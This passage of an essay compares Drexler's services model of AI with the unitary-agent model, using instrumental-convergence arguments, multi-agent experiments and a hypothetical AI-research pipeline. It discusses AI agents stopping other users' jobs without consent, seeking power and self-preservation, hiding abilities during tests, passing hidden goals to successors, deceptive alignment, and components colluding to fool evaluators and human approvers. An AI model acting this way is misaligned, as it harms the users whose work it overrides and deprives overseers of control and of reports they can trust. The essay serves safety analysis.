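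Larger teams left more of the work undone. When the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with one of OpenAI's models. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to book urgent patients and rebook whoever lost a place. Opus 5 agents that shared notes but could not message one another succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for agents that could message. In another setting, agents placed group orders in which one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. In nearly every run, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that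 agent's prompt before it ordered in only about half to two-thirds of runs.

The groups are best described as several agents because they had no common goal. They also had no settled way of ranking one user's needs against another's, a gap Drexler pointed to. The results differ slightly from his claim that rational agents can make everyone worse off, because a lower total can still leave some users better off. But larger teams, which scored lower, also spent more on jobs that nobody finished, which is closer to pure waste.

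Many of these failures occurred when agents stayed idle or acted before reading their messages, and had little to do with conflicting interests, unlike the formal example of the flooded server. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran the orders without the block.

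Adding a team lead to the computing budget helped at every team size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users. The lead supplied the common ranking that the group had lacked, so the group behaved more like one agent while each user kept a separate representative. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces often have no one to appoint a lead. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can sometimes fill that gap themselves, but the ranking they adopt may not be one that any user would have chosen.

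## What the choice of model changes in safety analysis

Whether people treat a group of AI components as one agent or as a set of services affects which dangers they look for and what they try to repair. The biggest difference comes from instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that very different agents would seek resources and self-preservation. The argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, meaning outcomes pursued for their own sake. It doesn't apply to a system that only reasons about goals, such as a language model that can explain why a bank robber needs a getaway car without trying to get one. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler complains that many discussions drop this condition and apply the argument to any sufficiently intelligent system.

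### Goals with limits

Drexler argues that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis limits how widely instrumental convergence applies. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, an extremely intelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence, and seizing a data centre would only delay that task. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration, or could be made so, including managerial tasks such as choosing which services to use and checking their quality.

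A modest goal does not always limit the resources a system uses. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark, from around 1990, that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck endlessly that they met the specifications.

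Suppose the agent starts with a 10 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5 and the seventh by about 0.08. If checking has no downside, another check is always worth doing. If the agent counts each check as equal to a loss of 0.1 percentage points in its chance of success, it stops after six.

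Bostrom's example holds only if checking uses nothing that counts against the goal, whereas Drexler's services work to deadlines and budgets, so both can be right. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that optimising such a task means using fewer resources. But a budget limits only the resources it counts. If it counts rented computers but not stolen ones, breaking into a stranger's server lowers the system's recorded spending. A task therefore needs limits on the means as well as on the goal.

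### What follows if the system maximises utility

Tarsney worked out what an analyst can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. The derivation goes roughly like this:

1. The agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney picks its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any pattern of utilities. The one exception is a function that values all outcomes equally, which gets zero probability because a system like that hardly counts as an agent.
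2. Every situation offers the agent a set of lotteries over outcomes. One situation gives it more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones.
3. The agent cannot lose by having the larger set, since it can still choose anything in the smaller one. Some utility functions favour one of the extra lotteries, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

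For example, suppose one vending machine sells tea and coffee and another sells tea, coffee and juice. A third of random agents like juice best, so they go to the second machine. The others can get their favourite from either machine, so half of them also go to the second. In total, two-thirds choose the machine with more options.

If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every random agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually offers such a larger set, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it has other options too.

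Real choices are rarely so tidy, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leave the others at about 8 per cent each. Which is better depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes. If it gives a utility of 1 to the outcomes it likes and 0 to the rest, the expected utilities are:

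| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one of the ten | 0.11 | 0.25 |

If we don't know which kind of agent this is, we can't predict its choice by asking which option gives it more power. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. This difficulty is smallest for an agent close to absolute power and greatest in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

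Other philosophers doubt that the argument establishes even this much. Gallow also used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them, and objects that certain definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney's definitions avoid the worst of this problem because they do not mention the agent's own goals, though he admits that his first results are fairly elementary.

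The more important limit for an analyst is that the derivation assumes an expected-utility maximiser, so it cannot show that a given system is one. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation turns every system into a maximiser. He also does not claim that real systems have random goals, which developers try to prevent.

### An AI-research pipeline analysed twice

A company could automate part of its AI research with components that all run on language models. Proposers suggest changes to the company's next model, coders make the changes, and evaluators test the results. A person approves what goes into the finished version.

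An analyst who treats this pipeline as one agent first asks what it is trying to achieve and whether that matches its assignment. Tarsney's reasoning then suggests that requests for permanent memory or internet access deserve more suspicion than a request for a small change to a training setting, because they would give the pipeline many more options.

If the pipeline has a goal of its own, it has a reason to build that goal into the successor model it is helping to make. Bostrom thought that software agents might care more about preserving their goals than any particular copy of themselves, because copies are easy to make. The analyst would therefore look for changes in the successor's behaviour that nobody had proposed. The analyst could also test whether the components act differently when they expect the person to read everything.

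Someone who treats the pipeline as a set of services would probably examine the evaluators first. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is a real improvement, and the evaluators pass 90 per cent of good proposals and 5 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, along with about 50 of the 990 bad ones. So about 85 per cent of the changes that reach the approver are bad, even though the evaluators are fairly accurate and no part of the pipeline is optimizing for a bad result.

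If a second evaluator's mistakes are independent of the first one's, it would pass only two or three of the 50 bad proposals. But if both evaluators run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the second could pass all 50.

The analyst would also ask who is responsible for what. The proposers might expect the evaluators to catch safety problems, the evaluators might test only performance, and the approver might assume that someone had looked at the whole model. Teams of coding agents failed in a similar way in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues.

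The people who give the pipeline its tasks are another source of risk. If an employee orders a model for breaking into banks, the pipeline can do serious harm even when every component works perfectly. The company's ordinary aims also matter. In *Book Review*, Alexander (2019) connects Drexler's report with Paul Christiano's worry that AI will be better at increasing clicks or profits than at pursuing vaguer aims, such as giving users something of real value. AI would then strengthen whoever has an easily measured goal, even with no fault in the AI itself.

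The table shows which hazards each way of thinking brings to mind.

| Hazard | One agent | Services |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline hides its abilities during tests | Yes | No |
| It passes a goal of its own to the next model | Yes | No |
| It seeks access that its task does not require | Yes | No |
| Evaluators pass bad changes by chance | No | Yes |
| Evaluators share a blind spot | No | Yes |
| Nobody checks the finished model as a whole | No | Yes |
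| An employee orders a harmful model | No | Yes |
| The company profits from a harmful result | No | Yes |
| Proposers find changes that fool the evaluators | Yes | Yes |

A careful analyst could add any of these hazards to either list. But people under time pressure tend to check for the hazards their model of the system suggests, and these two models suggest few of the same hazards.

The same observation can also fit both models. Suppose the pipeline's computing budget doubles every few months. Someone looking for an agent could see this as a sign of power-seeking. Drexler's alternative explanation is that companies maintain, protect, improve and expand systems that provide useful services, so those systems tend to survive and gain resources even if they have no plan to do so. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the biologist's word for movements like a plant's growth towards light. The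 global economy has them too, and he thinks describing them as a "will" can be useful but does not make the economy a willful agent.

To help separate the two explanations, the company could tell the components that its budget decisions will now depend on a different kind of result, while leaving their task unchanged. If the proposals stay the same, the company's own decisions probably explain the growth. If the proposals shift towards whatever now brings in more computing power, something in the pipeline is responding to the budget. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents works on the same principle.

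### The risks that Drexler names

Drexler does not present services as safe. His 2019 report lists several dangers:

- People could use AI services to build the kind of self-modifying agent that Bostrom fears.
- Bad actors could use them to do deliberate harm.
- Useful services could damage businesses, employment, privacy or military security, even when nobody means any harm.
- Services could be seductive or addictive, so that people welcome what harms them.
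- Connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Drexler thinks the problem is especially difficult when people deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In one example, a reinforcement-learning system with internet access has the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make that happen. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it.

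The main concern in *The Resource Frame* is AI that succeeds at pleasing people. Developers and customers keep the systems that seem most useful and appealing, so AI may become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, in ways that harm their judgement, abilities and values. Social media already works somewhat like this. The 2026 essay calls the possible consequences catastrophic, so it does not fit Alexander's reading of the 2019 report as advice to concentrate on relatively mild failures.

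Both analyses of the pipeline could miss this danger. Suppose the company's next product is a homework tutor, and the evaluators score each version by how satisfied students are. A version that just gives students the answers might score highest. It has no hidden goal, and the evaluators have measured satisfaction correctly, but the students learn very little. To catch the problem, someone has to ask whether satisfaction was the right thing to measure. Drexler says that limiting the harm from such products raises questions about values and policy that may be intractable, so he does not suggest that a better model of AI would solve the problem.

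*Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds other risks, including deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Drexler describes these as engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of high capability. He may be right, but it is hard to look for deceptive alignment without considering that a system might have a goal to hide. An analyst working from his list therefore has a reason to use the agent model at least some of the time.

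### Changing the goals or changing the organisation

If the danger is that a system has the wrong goal, the natural remedy is to give it a better one. Developers can train it towards the behaviour they want, check whether that behaviour lasts in unfamiliar situations, and try to ensure that it accepts correction. The main difficulty is that good behaviour does not prove that the system has a good goal. Bostrom points out that an agent might cooperate with people only while cooperation serves its final goal, and turn against them when it no longer does.

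Drexler puts more weight on how people divide the work. He wants them to get trustworthy results without having to trust every component. Several systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. Further systems would carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. Developers could also restrict what each component knows and restart it between tasks so that it carries nothing over.

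This arrangement fails if the components work together to deceive people. Drexler thinks that such collusion is easy to prevent, and lists what makes it more or less likely:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few components | There are many |
| They have similar histories and objectives | They differ, or have opposing objectives |
| They make repeated decisions that all can see | Each decides once, mostly out of the others' sight |
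| It can succeed even if some refuse to join | One refusal is enough to expose it |

The imagined pipeline does badly on this list if it consists of copies of one model that share a log and work together for months. Using several unrelated models would be safer but cost more. Even a sensible plan to separate components can fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Drexler's conditions are useful because engineers can check them, but a company does not meet them just by calling its components services.

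The two kinds of remedy can also conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues appointed a safety lead, which addresses unclear responsibility well. But someone worried about a hidden agent would be uneasy about letting one component see and alter the whole system.

Human approval involves a similar choice. If the pipeline might be deceptive, the approver should probably keep secret which proposals they will inspect closely. If the larger problem is an overworked approver, reducing the number of proposals and making them easier to understand would help more. A company can do both, but it needs to know which problem it is trying to solve.

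### Two kinds of mistake

An analyst can assume an agent where there is none, or miss one that is there.

Someone who wrongly assumes that a system is an agent may spend months searching for a hidden goal while faulty evaluators go on approving bad changes. They may also give up useful safeguards. A company might refuse to let AI systems check one another because it expects them to conspire, even though a varied group of checkers would have caught many more errors. Drexler particularly objects to giving up such checks, since he wants people to use highly capable AI to make other AI safer. Wrongly assuming an agent often becomes apparent in ordinary use, though, because the bad changes keep causing trouble.

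Failing to recognise an agent could be much worse than mistaking another kind of system for one, and experience is less likely to correct the mistake in time. A system with a reason to hide its goal could look like a well-run set of services until it had a chance to act. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

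A much lower probability could also justify precautions. If $p$ is the chance that the pipeline contains a dangerous agent, $L$ is the loss from missing it, and $C$ is the cost of precautions that would prevent that loss, the precautions are worth taking when

$$p \times L > C$$

If missing an agent would lose 10,000 times what a test for one costs, the test is worth running whenever the probability that the system is an agent is above 1 in 10,000. So someone can think the agent model is probably wrong about a system and still have good reason to test for an agent.

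However, the formula holds only if the precautions work and take nothing away from other safety work. Suppose a team has time for only one project. Looking for hidden goals could cut a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 by a twentieth, which reduces the expected loss by 0.5. Improving the evaluators could halve a 50 per cent chance of a loss of 10, which reduces it by 2.5. Different figures could favour the search for hidden goals, so a team has to consider how much its work would reduce each danger as well as how bad the worst outcome would be.

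### The agent model as a worst-case test

Security engineers routinely design systems as if a clever attacker were trying to break in, though they know most users are harmless. Safety analysts can use the agent model in the same way. They can ask whether the pipeline's safeguards would hold if its components shared a hidden goal, without believing that they do.

Drexler recommends studying agents alongside the design of services, and suggests using models of unitary agents as guides to the risks in composite systems. When he analyzes collusion, he treats the components as possible deceivers. But he disagrees with people who make the agent model their main description of AI.

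Passing such a test also doesn't guarantee safety in other respects. A pipeline that could withstand a scheming component might still fail by accident, as many of the systems researchers have tested do, or follow a reckless owner's instructions exactly.

Drexler says picturing AI as a creature leads to "misallocated safety efforts", but he does not measure how researchers divide their time or how much harm each kind of failure has caused. His claim is more convincing when applied to particular systems, such as a recommender whose harm comes from what its owner rewards it for.

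### If services describe only the early period

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo says he thinks services may be a good model of the early steps towards very advanced AI but a worse one of the period that worries him most. He doubts that powerful services can be both safe and competitive, and he expects unified agents to overtake them eventually because an agent would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving itself. He also worries that the idea of a service, though clear enough for present systems, may become vague for much more powerful ones.

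Ngo still values the services model as a research programme because it makes people specify what tasks they expect AI to perform. He thinks technical researchers should concentrate on agents, but if research could reduce the danger from services much more easily than the danger from agents, services might deserve more of the effort.

Drexler expects people to have used services to build defences by then, so he and Ngo disagree partly about whether those defences would keep up. Nobody can settle that by studying today's systems. If Ngo is right, even a long and successful record with services would be weak evidence of how well people could control the agents that replaced them.

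The change might also happen gradually inside one company. The company could start by letting the proposers in its research pipeline keep their memories between projects. Later, it might let the evaluators approve small changes without a person, and then merge the proposers, coders and evaluators because they all need the same knowledge. None of these steps looks like a decision to build an agent, but together they would produce one lasting system that chooses what to do, does it and judges the results. An analyst who chose the services model at the start could easily miss this, so it makes sense to repeat the agent analysis whenever the company adds memory, lengthens the tasks or removes a human decision.
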